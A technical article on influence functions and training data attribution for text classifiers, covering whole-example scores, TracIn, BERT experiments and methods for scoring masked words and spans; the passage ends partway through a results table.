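# Influence Functions for Text Classifiers at the Level of Tokens and Spans

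## What influence functions estimate, and what changes when the unit is part of a text

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one observation in its data were given slightly more weight or removed. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s, largely to find outliers in small regression problems. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning, where the aim is usually to trace a prediction back to the training examples behind it. This problem is now called training data attribution, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) devotes a chapter to it. Most of this work scores whole training examples. The meaning of a score for a single word or phrase within an example is much less obvious.

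A text classifier takes a text and outputs one label, such as positive or negative for a film review. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's embedding, a list of learned numbers. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, passes these embeddings through a stack of layers, each of which mixes every token's numbers with those of the other tokens. The classifier then turns the last layer's output into one probability per label. The loss is a single number for the whole text, typically minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. Training adjusts the weights, including the embeddings, to make the average loss small.

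In the running example in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a classifier gives the phrase "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" a 91% probability of being positive. One kind of explanation is a heatmap over the phrase, which might highlight "best". Influence scores instead identify which training texts led the model to this label. In the paper's invented illustration, a training review about a "delightfully unpredictable, hilarious comedy" scores 3.82, and a negative review of a "loud and thoroughly obnoxious comedy" scores −1.51.

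### Deleting one example

The plainest way to get such a number is to delete a training text, train again and look at the same prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, define leave-one-out influence as

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{LOO}}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta).$$

Here $z$ is a training text with its label, $z_{\text{test}}$ is the test text, $L$ is the loss, $\hat\theta$ are the weights after normal training, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ are the weights after training without $z$. A positive value means that removing $z$ raises the test loss, so training on $z$ lowered it. Every score below uses this sign convention. Koh and Liang's formula uses the opposite convention (negative means helpful), as does Zhu and Cangelosi's 2025 review, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*.

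The test loss also needs a label. With the true label, a positive score means the training text helps the model predict correctly, whereas with the label the model predicted, it means the text makes the model more confident in that prediction, whether or not it is correct. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), an early application to text classifiers, uses the predicted label, which suits tracing a prediction back to the training texts behind it.

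Leave-one-out retraining is easy to understand but impractical, because scoring $n$ training texts takes $n+1$ training runs. It is also noisy, because changing the random seed can change the model's output on a test text more than deleting one training text would. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that estimating one example's influence to within a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ models, so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many.

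### The derivation

Koh and Liang get around the retraining by asking about a very small change instead of a deletion. Write the average training loss as $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$, with $\hat\theta$ the weights that minimise it. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$ and ends at slightly different weights $\hat\theta_\epsilon$. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

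$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$. Differentiating it at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

$$H \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$. That is how the weights move. The chain rule turns it into a change in the test loss:

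$$\frac{dL(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Each example starts out with weight $1/n$ in the average, so deleting $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying by that gives the influence score:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}}) = \frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

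A simple example shows how accurate the approximation can be. If we fit a single number $\theta$ to $n$ numbers with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, the best $\theta$ is their average and the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that deleting $z$ shifts the average by $(\hat\theta - z)/n$, and the true shift is $(\hat\theta - z)/(n-1)$. The estimate is 10% too small with ten numbers and 0.01% too small with ten thousand.

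The Hessian is the most computationally demanding part of the formula, but leaving it out can make the estimates misleading. Koh and Liang tested this with logistic regression, a linear classifier, on handwritten 1s and 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image with the test image's label came out as helpful and every other image as harmful. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative either, and the labels alone decide the sign of the influence. A linear classifier over word counts would have the same problem, since word counts are never negative. With the Hessian included, many images that shared the test image's label turned out to be harmful. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the weights, so an example moves the weights further in a direction that few other examples constrain.

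### What a transformer breaks, and the repairs

The derivation requires a twice-differentiable loss, a strictly convex $R$ with a single minimum, and training that has reached that minimum. Regularised logistic regression meets these conditions. A transformer's loss surface isn't convex, and practitioners normally stop training well short of a minimum.

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with real deletions. For logistic regression on the MNIST digit images, with 55,000 training images, predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. For a small convolutional network that had not converged, the Pearson correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images.

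Pearson correlation measures how close pairs of numbers lie to a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation does the same after replacing each number with its rank, so it depends only on their order. If a method predicts changes of 1, 2 and 3 and the actual changes are 1, 2 and 30, the Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.88. Predictions that are all ten times too small can still have a correlation of 1 by either measure.

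The 0.86 also depends partly on how Koh and Liang retrained the network. They continued training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps without the deleted image, whereas a stricter test would have started from scratch. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that continuing from the trained weights is closer to what the formula describes, since the formula applies only near $\hat\theta$. They found that influence estimates matched the results of retraining for logistic regression but matched them poorly for neural networks.

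Away from a minimum, the Hessian may have zero or negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the loss is flat or curves downward. With a zero eigenvalue the Hessian has no inverse, and with a negative one the inverse can move the weights in the wrong direction. The usual fix is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$, where $\lambda$ is a small positive number and $I$ is the identity matrix. Many implementations also replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses. Bae and colleagues show that damping amounts to adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \hat\theta\rVert^2$ on moving away from the trained weights. A damped score therefore estimates the effect of deletion on a model whose weights are kept near their trained values. Choosing $\lambda$ is hard because there may be no true answer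 to tune it against, and Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the computation can diverge when $\lambda$ is too small.

Then there is size. A classifier with 100 million weights has a Hessian with $10^{16}$ entries, which nobody can store, let alone invert. Software can, however, multiply the Hessian by a vector at roughly the cost of computing a gradient, without ever writing the matrix down. Koh and Liang build the inverse from such products. Starting from $r_0 = v$, where $v$ is the gradient of the test loss, they repeat

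$$r_j = v + (I - \tilde H_j)\, r_{j-1},$$

where $\tilde H_j$ is the Hessian of the loss on one randomly drawn training example. This is the matrix version of the series $1/a = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \dots$, and if the eigenvalues of $H$ lie between 0 and 1, $r_j$ approaches $H^{-1}v$ on average. The method goes by the name of LiSSA. For MNIST, 5,000 steps averaged over ten repeats were enough. The result depends only on the test text, so after one such computation each training text costs one gradient and one dot product.

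For deep networks, the recursion can need thousands of steps. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that stopping after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$ acts like extra damping of about $1/(\alpha J)$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $J = 1{,}000$, this extra damping is 0.1, ten times what Koh and Liang deliberately added for their network. It most affects directions of low curvature, and Wang and colleagues find that good scores depend on those directions. *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025) instead attributes LiSSA's errors to the random choice of examples.

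Wang and colleagues use a better solver and reach a Spearman correlation of around 0.5 between predicted and actual retraining results in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over several trained models. They test groups of examples by retraining on random halves of the data and checking whether the summed influence scores predict the outcome. Their settings include images, tables and a fine-tuned language model, but no text classifier.

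### TracIn

TracIn, the method Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduce in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follows the training run and needs neither the Hessian nor a minimum. If training uses one text at a time, each step on $z$ moves the weights and slightly changes the loss on the test text. The idealised influence of $z$ is the total drop in test loss over all the steps that used $z$. Summed over the whole training set, these influences equal the total fall in test loss from the start of training to the end.

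A single step of gradient descent moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$, with $\eta$ the step size, so to first order the test loss falls by $\eta\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta)$. Replaying every step would be impractical. TracIn in practice uses a handful of checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_i).$$

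If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that reduces the loss on $z$ also reduces it on the test text, and the score is positive without a sign change.

The first-order approximation was accurate on MNIST, where Pruthi and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual change in loss at each update. Using checkpoints is a cruder approximation. Late checkpoints contribute little because the gradients have shrunk by then, and in an image experiment different checkpoints identified mislabelled examples from different classes. Using only the final model can give noisy scores.

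TracIn also measures something different from leave-one-out retraining. If the training data contain the same text twice, deleting one copy will probably change nothing, so both copies get a leave-one-out influence near zero. TracIn bases each copy's influence on the training steps that copy caused. But with a single checkpoint, TracIn is the influence function with the identity matrix in place of the Hessian, up to a constant factor, and the example of the 1s and 7s shows what that substitution can hide.

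### A token has no loss term of its own

Pruthi and colleagues tried TracIn on a text classifier that sorts Wikipedia entries into 14 classes. One test text was about Manuel Azaña, a president of the Spanish Republic, whom the model correctly labelled as an office holder. Among the training texts the model classified correctly, the three that most raised the loss on this entry were all labelled "artist". They were about a Polish Renaissance poet, a member of an American boy band and an Irish musician. The first two entries call their subjects politicians, and the third calls its subject a politician's son. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that the data link politicians with artists. This is a sensible reading, but it depends on a person noticing the word "politician" in all three entries, and the word doesn't occur in the Azaña text. TracIn gave each entry a single score, which doesn't show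 which words mattered.

The obvious next step is to score the word itself, and here the derivation gives out. Deleting a whole example makes sense because the training loss is a sum with one term per example:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_{i,1},\dots,x_{i,T_i}),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $x_{i,1},\dots,x_{i,T_i}$ are the tokens of text $i$, $f_\theta$ is the classifier and $y_i$ is the label. The sum is over texts, not tokens, because the classifier takes all the tokens of a text together and each text has one loss. The derivation began by giving one term an extra weight $\epsilon$, but a single token such as "politician" has no term of its own to weight.

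Token-level influence is easier to define for language models, because they learn to predict each next token. As *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) explains, gradient-based methods score a document by the gradient of its mean token loss, and a mean splits into one part per token. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) instead compares each training token's log-probability under updated versions of the model. But the definition of a token's influence isn't settled. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) compares two kinds of token score and finds that they differ, probably because the two methods define influence differently. A token's loss term also measures only how well the model predicts that token, so deleting the term still leaves the token in the text as context for everything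 after it.

In a classifier, even physically deleting a word doesn't isolate its effect, because the deletion can also change how well the text fits its label. Another of the reviews that Madsen and colleagues use reads "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" and is labelled negative. Without "unfulfilling", the text is closer to praise but still has a negative label. It now resembles a mislabelled example, and examples that fit their label badly tend to have a large influence. Any score for "unfulfilling" based on this deletion mixes the effect of removing the word with the effect of the worse fit.

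So "removing a token" needs a definition before anyone can estimate its effect. Researchers have tried several:

- Replace the token with a mask, a neutral placeholder, and compare the score of the text before and after.
- Keep the token and ask how the score responds to a small nudge of its embedding.
- Leave the text as it is and split its gradient into parts that belong to particular words or positions.
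- In models that label every token, for instance to pick out names of people and places, remove the labels of some tokens and leave the words where they are.

Masking and label removal are edits to the dataset, so we can check the estimate by making the edit and retraining. A small change to an embedding or a share of a gradient doesn't correspond to such an edit.

Koh and Liang worked out the mathematics for the first option in 2017. They move weight from the original version of an example to an altered one, rather than only removing it. They note that this works for discrete changes such as swapping a word, although they did not test it on text. TracIn also seems able to show which part of an influential example matters, although Madsen and colleagues say that it cannot and that influence functions can, with extra computation. Pruthi and colleagues note that their checkpoint formula also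 applies to an example that was never in the training data, if the score is read as the influence the example would have had at those checkpoints. A masked copy of a training text is such an example, so the difference between its TracIn score and that of the original text is well defined.

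## Whole-example influence in BERT classifiers

In 2020, Xiaochuang Han, Byron Wallace and Yulia Tsvetkov tested whether Koh and Liang's approximation still works for BERT, a 2018 transformer that was then a common starting point for text classifiers. Their paper, *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, scores only whole training examples. The quality of such scores matters because later token-level methods build on them.

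Han and colleagues used BERT-Base, which has 12 layers. To reduce computation, they left the embeddings and the first eight layers fixed at their pretrained values and trained only the last four layers and the output layer. The influence scores cover only the trained weights. In this setup, a training text can't change the embedding of any word.

For sentiment they used SST-2, which consists of film-review snippets labelled positive or negative. For natural language inference they used MNLI, where each example pairs a premise sentence with a hypothesis sentence and the label records whether the premise entails the hypothesis. They merged MNLI's "neutral" and "contradiction" labels into "non-entailment". They trained each model on 10,000 examples. Accuracy was 89.6% on sentiment and 84.6% on inference.

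They then computed influence scores for 50 SST-2 texts and 30 pairs from HANS, a diagnostic set designed to detect models that rely on word overlap. In every HANS pair, all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise, but only half of the pairs are entailments. For instance, "the doctor near the actor danced" doesn't entail "the actor danced", but a model that only counts shared words would predict that it does. Scoring all 10,000 training examples for one test text took about ten minutes on one graphics card.

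### Deleting a thousand examples at a time

For each test text, Han and colleagues deleted 10% of the training examples, retrained the model, and measured how much its confidence in its original prediction changed. They chose the 10% in four ways and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

| Training examples deleted | Change in confidence, sentiment | Change in confidence, inference |
|---|---|---|
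| Most helpful 10% | −6.00% (±1.12) | −11.62% (±2.09) |
| Most harmful 10% | +0.17% (±0.50) | +2.01% (±1.44) |
| 10% with scores nearest zero | −1.30% (±0.54) | +1.01% (±0.97) |
| Random 10% | −1.67% (±0.54) | +0.13% (±1.07) |

Deleting the most helpful examples clearly lowers confidence more than deleting random ones. The evidence that the ranking identifies harmful examples is weaker. On the inference task, deleting the most harmful examples raised confidence by 2.01%, but deleting examples with scores near zero raised it by 1.01%, and the two ranges overlap.

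Han and colleagues conclude that influence functions behave reliably for BERT. Their test supports a narrower claim, because it measures the combined effect of the top 1,000 examples, which are 10% of the training data. A 6% drop averages 0.006% per example, far less than the variation between seeds. The order of examples within the top thousand doesn't affect the result either, so the scores could rank those examples at random and still pass.

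The random baseline also has a problem. The most helpful examples probably tend to have the label that the model predicted, as all four supporting examples printed in the paper do. If the two labels are equally common at first and all 1,000 deleted examples have the predicted label, that label's share of the training data falls from 50% to about 44%. This alone could make the model less confident in that label. A fairer baseline would delete random examples with the predicted label.

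Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, did use a baseline of this kind in a different experiment with BERT on SST-2. They took test texts the model had misclassified, changed the labels of the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong answer, and trained for up to 50 more steps. This corrected far more errors than changing the labels of random examples that had the wrongly predicted label, so the scores contain information beyond the label.

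Influence functions estimate the effect of a group of examples by adding up its members' scores. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested these sums for logistic regression on five datasets, deleting groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training data. Spearman correlations between predicted and actual effects were 0.89 to 0.99, although the predictions were usually too small. This accuracy for groups may not carry over to their individual members because, as Koh and colleagues point out, deleting just one of several similar examples may change very little.

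Influence scores have predicted the effects of single examples less well. Schioppa and colleagues reduced the weight of one SST-2 training example at a time and continued training BERT from a saved checkpoint, with the same batches in the same order. The scores predicted the changes in test loss well for the first few steps, but the correlation then fell quickly and stayed near zero. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports that when models were retrained with only one example missing, correlations between predicted and actual effects also dropped sharply for every method.

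### Deleting one word from the test text

Han and colleagues also looked at single words, though only in the test text. They gave each test token $t$ a saliency score,

$$-\nabla_{e(t)} L \cdot e(t),$$

where $e(t)$ is the token's embedding and $L$ is the loss for the predicted label. A positive value means that, to a first approximation, the token supports the prediction. They deleted the token with the most positive, the median or the most negative saliency, recomputed the influence of every training example, and counted how many of the top examples stayed the same. The top 0.1% is ten examples.

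| Token deleted from the test text | Sentiment, top 0.1% | Sentiment, top 1% | Inference, top 0.1% | Inference, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most negative saliency | 75.6% | 82.4% | 33.0% | 40.9% |
| Median saliency | 84.2% | 89.1% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| Most positive saliency | 65.2% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 54.9% |

As a baseline, deleting the median token from the test text replaces about two of the ten most influential training examples. On sentiment, deleting the most negative token replaces only about one more, but on inference it replaces nearly seven of the ten. One word can therefore largely determine which training examples rank as most influential, at least for these 30 HANS pairs.

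In the sentiment results, the most positive token mattered most, as Han and colleagues expected. The inference results were unexpected because the list changed most after deleting a word that counts against the prediction, which should leave the prediction in place. They take this as a sign that saliency maps and influence scores can explain an inference model very differently. Flipped predictions might be a simpler explanation for part of the drop. If deleting a word flips the predicted label and the scores then use the new label, the whole ranking reverses, because in a two-label model the loss gradients for the two labels point in exactly opposite directions. The paper doesn't report how often predictions flipped.

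Either way, the experiment changes only the test gradient, so we can't use it to learn which words in the training texts matter. Another experiment in the paper gets a little closer. Han and colleagues averaged the influence of training examples that contained a given salient test token and had the predicted label. On sentiment, examples containing the most positively salient token had higher average influence than examples containing the other tokens. On inference, the trend was reversed. But these averages are still for whole examples, so other words in them could be responsible.

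Han and colleagues had more success with word overlap between premise and hypothesis, a pattern that covers the whole text. If a model relies on overlap, the most influential training pairs, helpful or harmful, should have a lot of it. For each test pair, they fitted a quadratic curve to overlap against influence. A positive quadratic coefficient means overlap is higher at both ends of the influence ranking. The average coefficient was 0.0033 for HANS pairs and only 0.00065 for 50 ordinary MNLI pairs, so overlap seems to matter much less on natural text. When they added "not" to the hypotheses of HANS entailments, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, and the coefficient for negation words rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027.

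This method can only test a pattern that someone has already thought of. Han and colleagues also warn that finding the pattern in influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model used it.

### Cheaper substitutes for the full score

At ten minutes per test text, large experiments are impractical, and scoring every word separately could multiply the cost. Many token-level methods therefore use a cheaper score. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, compared several of these on BERT models for SST-2 and MNLI:

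- Influence functions on the top five layers, or on the last linear layer alone.
- Gradient products, which leave out the Hessian.
- Similarity search, which ranks training texts by how close their final-layer representations are to that of the test text.

Processing one test text took about five minutes with the top five layers, under 0.01 seconds with the last layer and under 0.0001 seconds with similarity search. For all 1,821 SST-2 test texts, that is about six days with the top five layers and under 0.2 seconds with similarity search.

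Pezeshkpour and colleagues ranked 500 training examples for each of 100 test texts. The last-layer ranking correlated highly with the five-layer ranking, and leaving out the Hessian barely changed the order. Rankings from similarity search agreed only modestly with those from the gradient methods.

Their result for the Hessian may partly reflect how people compute it. LiSSA needs a large scaling factor to stay stable on BERT, and Han and colleagues divided the Hessian by 10,000. If their damping of 0.003 applies to the scaled-down matrix, it equals damping of 30 on the original. If it applies to the original matrix, then stopping after 2,500 steps of size 1/10,000 adds damping of about 4, by Wang and colleagues' formula for early stopping. Schioppa and colleagues note that most eigenvalues of a neural network's Hessian lie near zero. In most directions, then, the damping is much larger than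 the eigenvalue, so the damped Hessian is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which doesn't affect the ranking. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also used a large scaling factor. Damping can't be the full explanation, though, because the two kinds of score also picked very similar top examples with the last layer alone, where the Hessian is small enough to invert accurately.

The agreement doesn't hold everywhere. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used logistic regression on images of clothing, where they could compute the Hessian accurately. Rankings with the inverse Hessian were nearly uncorrelated with rankings based on a single gradient step. They argue that the inverse-Hessian rankings estimate what happens if the model trains all the way to a new minimum, while the gradient-step rankings estimate what happens after one update.

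For the last layer, we can write the score without a Hessian explicitly. Let $f$ be the final representation of a training text, $p$ the predicted probabilities and $y$ a vector with a 1 for the text's label and 0 elsewhere. Ignoring the bias term, the gradient product is

$$\big[(p_{\text{test}} - y_{\text{test}})\cdot(p - y)\big]\,\big[f_{\text{test}}\cdot f\big].$$

The first bracket depends on how badly the model fits the labels of the two texts, and the second measures similarity. In binary classification, the first bracket is 90 times as large for a training text whose label the model gives probability 0.10 as for one whose label it gives 0.99. A few badly fitted texts can therefore top the ranking for almost any test text.

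Pezeshkpour and colleagues saw this when they used each SST-2 training text as its own test text and checked whether it came first in its own ranking. It did so 0.01% of the time with the plain influence function or gradient product. Dividing the gradient product by the lengths of the gradients, which turns it into a cosine, raised this to 95.9%. Adding a random token or replacing one barely changed the cosine's hit rate, but removing one cut it to 65.3%. On MNLI, where they removed a token from both sentences, the rate fell to 32.8%. They don't explain why removing a token matters so much more than replacing it.

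They also ran deletion tests for 50 test texts, using only the last-layer versions. On sentiment, deleting the top 500 training examples lowered the predicted label's probability by 0.526 with influence functions, 0.516 without the Hessian and 0.540 with similarity search by Euclidean distance. Random deletion lowered it by 0.021. These drops are hard to reconcile with the 6% that Han and colleagues found after deleting twice as many examples. The studies used different samples of SST-2 and scored different sets of weights, but neither difference obviously explains such a large gap.

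On the inference task, the same deletion gave drops of 0.407 with influence functions and 0.266 with similarity search. With only 50 examples deleted, influence functions did no better than chance (0.042 against 0.039), while similarity search gave a drop of 0.102.

However, similarity search ignores the training label, so it can't distinguish a helpful example from a harmful one. When Li and colleagues gave 20% of an image classifier's training data wrong labels, similarity search was barely better than random at finding them, and influence functions did much better. Similarity search is more useful as a first filter. In *FastIF*, Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) searched the roughly 390,000 MNLI training examples for the 50,000 nearest to a test text, and this subset contained close to 60% of the most influential examples. A random subset would contain about 15%. The nearest 5,000 contained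 20%, compared with 1.5% for a random subset.

The choice of score can also change what we conclude about a shortcut. For HANS pairs that the model wrongly labelled as entailments, Pezeshkpour and colleagues measured the word overlap in the most influential training pair. It averaged 0.43 with last-layer influence functions, barely above the 0.40 for random pairs, but 0.55 with the cosine version and 0.56 with similarity search by Euclidean distance. Han and colleagues had found high overlap among influential examples using four layers and no cosine normalisation. The last layer might miss some of the effect. A related objection in later work on word embeddings is that the network has already mixed the words together by the last layer.

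## Masking a word or span in the training text

A whole-example score can show that a review affected a prediction, but not whether the word "unfulfilling" or "suspense" was responsible. The most direct way to find out is to mask the word and score the review again. Let $z$ be the original training text, and let $z_{\setminus s}$ be a copy with the same label in which mask tokens replace the span $s$. We want to know how the test loss would differ if the model had trained on $z_{\setminus s}$ instead of $z$.

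### The replacement formula

Koh and Liang derive the answer by moving a small weight $\epsilon$ from the original text to the altered copy, so that training minimises

$$R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z_{\setminus s},\theta) - \epsilon L(z,\theta).$$

Setting the gradient to zero and differentiating at $\epsilon = 0$, as for a single example, gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\big[\nabla L(z_{\setminus s},\hat\theta) - \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\big].$$

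The original text starts out with weight $1/n$, so $\epsilon = 1/n$ moves all of its weight to the masked copy. The chain rule then gives the predicted change in test loss, which is the masked-span influence:

$$\mathcal{I}(s,z_{\text{test}}) = \frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\big[\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) - \nabla L(z_{\setminus s},\hat\theta)\big].$$

The span's influence is the score of the original text minus the score of the masked copy. If the difference is positive, masking the span would raise the test loss.

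The original and masked texts do not have to be similar. For any $\epsilon$ between 0 and $1/n$, the training data contain both complete texts, each with its own weight, and never a half-masked text. The approximation works for words because it depends on the change in these weights, not on the size of the edit.

The effect of replacing a training example is in one respect easier to predict than the effect of deleting it, because replacement keeps the total weight of the training data the same. When the model is just the average of $n = 10$ numbers, the influence formula underestimates the effect of deleting one of them by 10%, but it correctly predicts that replacing $z$ with $\tilde z$ shifts the average by exactly $(\tilde z - z)/n$. For a transformer, the prediction may not be exact even for replacement, because the loss can curve differently for the masked text.

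The extra computation is modest, because each span needs only one more gradient. For 10,000 training texts of 20 words each, scoring every word takes 200,000 gradients on top of the 10,000 for the whole texts.

Masking a word, like deleting one, can leave a text that no longer fits its label, and this can reverse the sign of the score. The scores of single words also may not add up to the score of the text. For example, masking either adjective in "dull and boring" may change little, while masking both changes a lot.

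### From a training word to a test word

Meng, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Pair the Dots*, applied the formula to single words. They wanted to know which words in the training data make a model rely on a particular word in the test text. They measure this reliance by the test word's saliency $w$: the derivative of the predicted probability with respect to the word's embedding, summed over the embedding's dimensions. They then put $w$ in the place of the test loss. To hide a training word, they use the unknown-word token, a placeholder for words outside the vocabulary. The score of the training word is

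$$-\nabla_\theta w^\top H^{-1}\big[\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) - \nabla L(z_{\setminus s},\hat\theta)\big].$$

A positive score means that the training word makes the test word more salient. The score doesn't measure whether the training word lowers the test loss.

Meng and colleagues support their word scores only with examples. For the test sentence "i loved it!", the salient word was "loved", and BERT's most influential training texts included "i loved this film" and "old people will love this movie", with "loved" and "love" as the top-scoring words. The TreeLSTM, an older network, also ranked a text about "an ideal love story" among its top five. They conclude that BERT distinguishes the two senses of "love" and that this explains its better accuracy, but one test sentence is weak evidence for that.

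A more useful example is a review that the model misclassified as positive. The review advises that the best way to enjoy a film is to expect less of it, and "best" was the salient word. The training texts that influenced this prediction included "another best of the year selection". This plausibly explains the error, but a simple search for "best" would have found the same text.

Meng and colleagues also retrained models on altered words, which comes closer to testing the formula. For each test text, they picked training texts and replaced a word in each with a synonym, aiming to make the model rely less on the salient test word. BERT's accuracy on IMDB film reviews fell from 93.2% to 68.1% with one altered training text per test text, and to zero with twenty. On AG News, a set of news articles in four classes, one alteration per test text lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 76.8%.

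These effects are surprisingly large. Guessing would get about half of the IMDB reviews right, so an accuracy of zero means that the model reversed every prediction after training on correctly labelled reviews with some synonyms swapped in. IMDB has 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews, so even one edit per test review could alter much of the training set. Meng and colleagues don't report results for swapping random words, so we can't tell how much the scores contributed. Their printed rule for choosing a synonym also maximises a quantity that, by their own definition, they should minimise.

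### Spans in both texts

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP*, extended masking to spans of any length and, in some of their scores, masked a span in the test text as well. To keep the formulas short, write $g(\cdot)$ for the gradient of the loss at the final weights, and $z_{\text{test}\setminus t}$ for the test text with span $t$ masked. Their first score, IF+, is the masked-span influence without the factor $1/n$:

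$$\text{IF}^{+} = g(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\big[g(z) - g(z_{\setminus s})\big].$$

The second, IF++, concerns the importance of the test span, which they define as the rise in test loss when the mask hides it, $L(z_{\text{test}\setminus t}) - L(z_{\text{test}})$. The score is the rate at which this importance changes as weight moves from the original training text to the masked one:

$$\text{IF}^{++} = \big[g(z_{\text{test}\setminus t}) - g(z_{\text{test}})\big]^\top H^{-1}\big[g(z) - g(z_{\setminus s})\big].$$

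IF++ can therefore link one phrase to another. If a review praises the service and criticises the food, a researcher can use IF++ to look for the training phrases that made the model rely on "the service was impeccable".

TracIn+ and TracIn++ use the same differences without the Hessian. Zhang and colleagues object that TracIn's early checkpoints may be far from the model that made the prediction. They replace the checkpoints with variants of the final model. Starting from the final weights $\hat\theta$, they draw a random batch of training texts and take one training step, which gives the weights $\hat\theta + \delta_i$. They do this three times, starting from $\hat\theta$ each time. With $g_i$ for the gradient at the $i$-th variant,

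$$\text{TracIn}^{+} = \sum_i g_i(z_{\text{test}})\cdot\big[g_i(z) - g_i(z_{\setminus s})\big],$$

$$\text{TracIn}^{++} = \sum_i \big[g_i(z_{\text{test}\setminus t}) - g_i(z_{\text{test}})\big]\cdot\big[g_i(z) - g_i(z_{\setminus s})\big].$$

TracIn++ needs four gradients per variant, one for each version of the two texts. The whole-example version with the same model variants is TracInF.

### The experiments on MAMS and Sentihood

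Zhang and colleagues used two datasets in which one text can express several opinions. MAMS has 11,186 training examples, many about restaurants, and Sentihood has 2,977 about neighbourhoods. Each input is a text and an aspect, such as "service" or "food", and the label is the sentiment towards that aspect. This setting suits span scores because usually only one phrase in the text is relevant to the label.

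Their classifier was RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer variant of BERT. They tuned only the last two layers and the output layers, and reached 88.3% accuracy on MAMS and 97.6% on Sentihood.

To find the phrase for each aspect, they asked a reading-comprehension model questions such as "How is the service?" and used its answer as the span. When it returned nothing or the whole text, they used the words around the aspect term up to the nearest sentence boundary. In a sample of 100 spans, the model found exactly the right words about 70% of the time. They dropped test texts with wrong spans but left the errors in the training texts, hoping that wrong spans would get low scores.

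They then ranked the training examples for 200 test texts from each dataset and evaluated the top $K$ of each ranking in two ways. Label agreement is the percentage of the top examples with the same label as the test text. Semantic agreement is the cosine similarity between the model's representations of the training and test spans. The table gives both for $K = 10$, with the cosine multiplied by 100.

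| Method | MAMS, semantic | MAMS, label | Sentihood, semantic | Sentihood, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF | 14.22 | 21.63 | 4.69 | 53.00 |
| IF+ | 17.17 | 25.66 | 4.75 | 41.91 |
| IF++ | 21.74 | 65.41 | 22.54 | 61.96 |
| TracInF | 15.89 | 38.20 | 3.07 | 55.91 |
| TracIn+ | 22.65 | 8.60 | 0.98 | 18.22 |
| TracIn++ | 23.92 | 78.03 | 26.21 | 66.65 |

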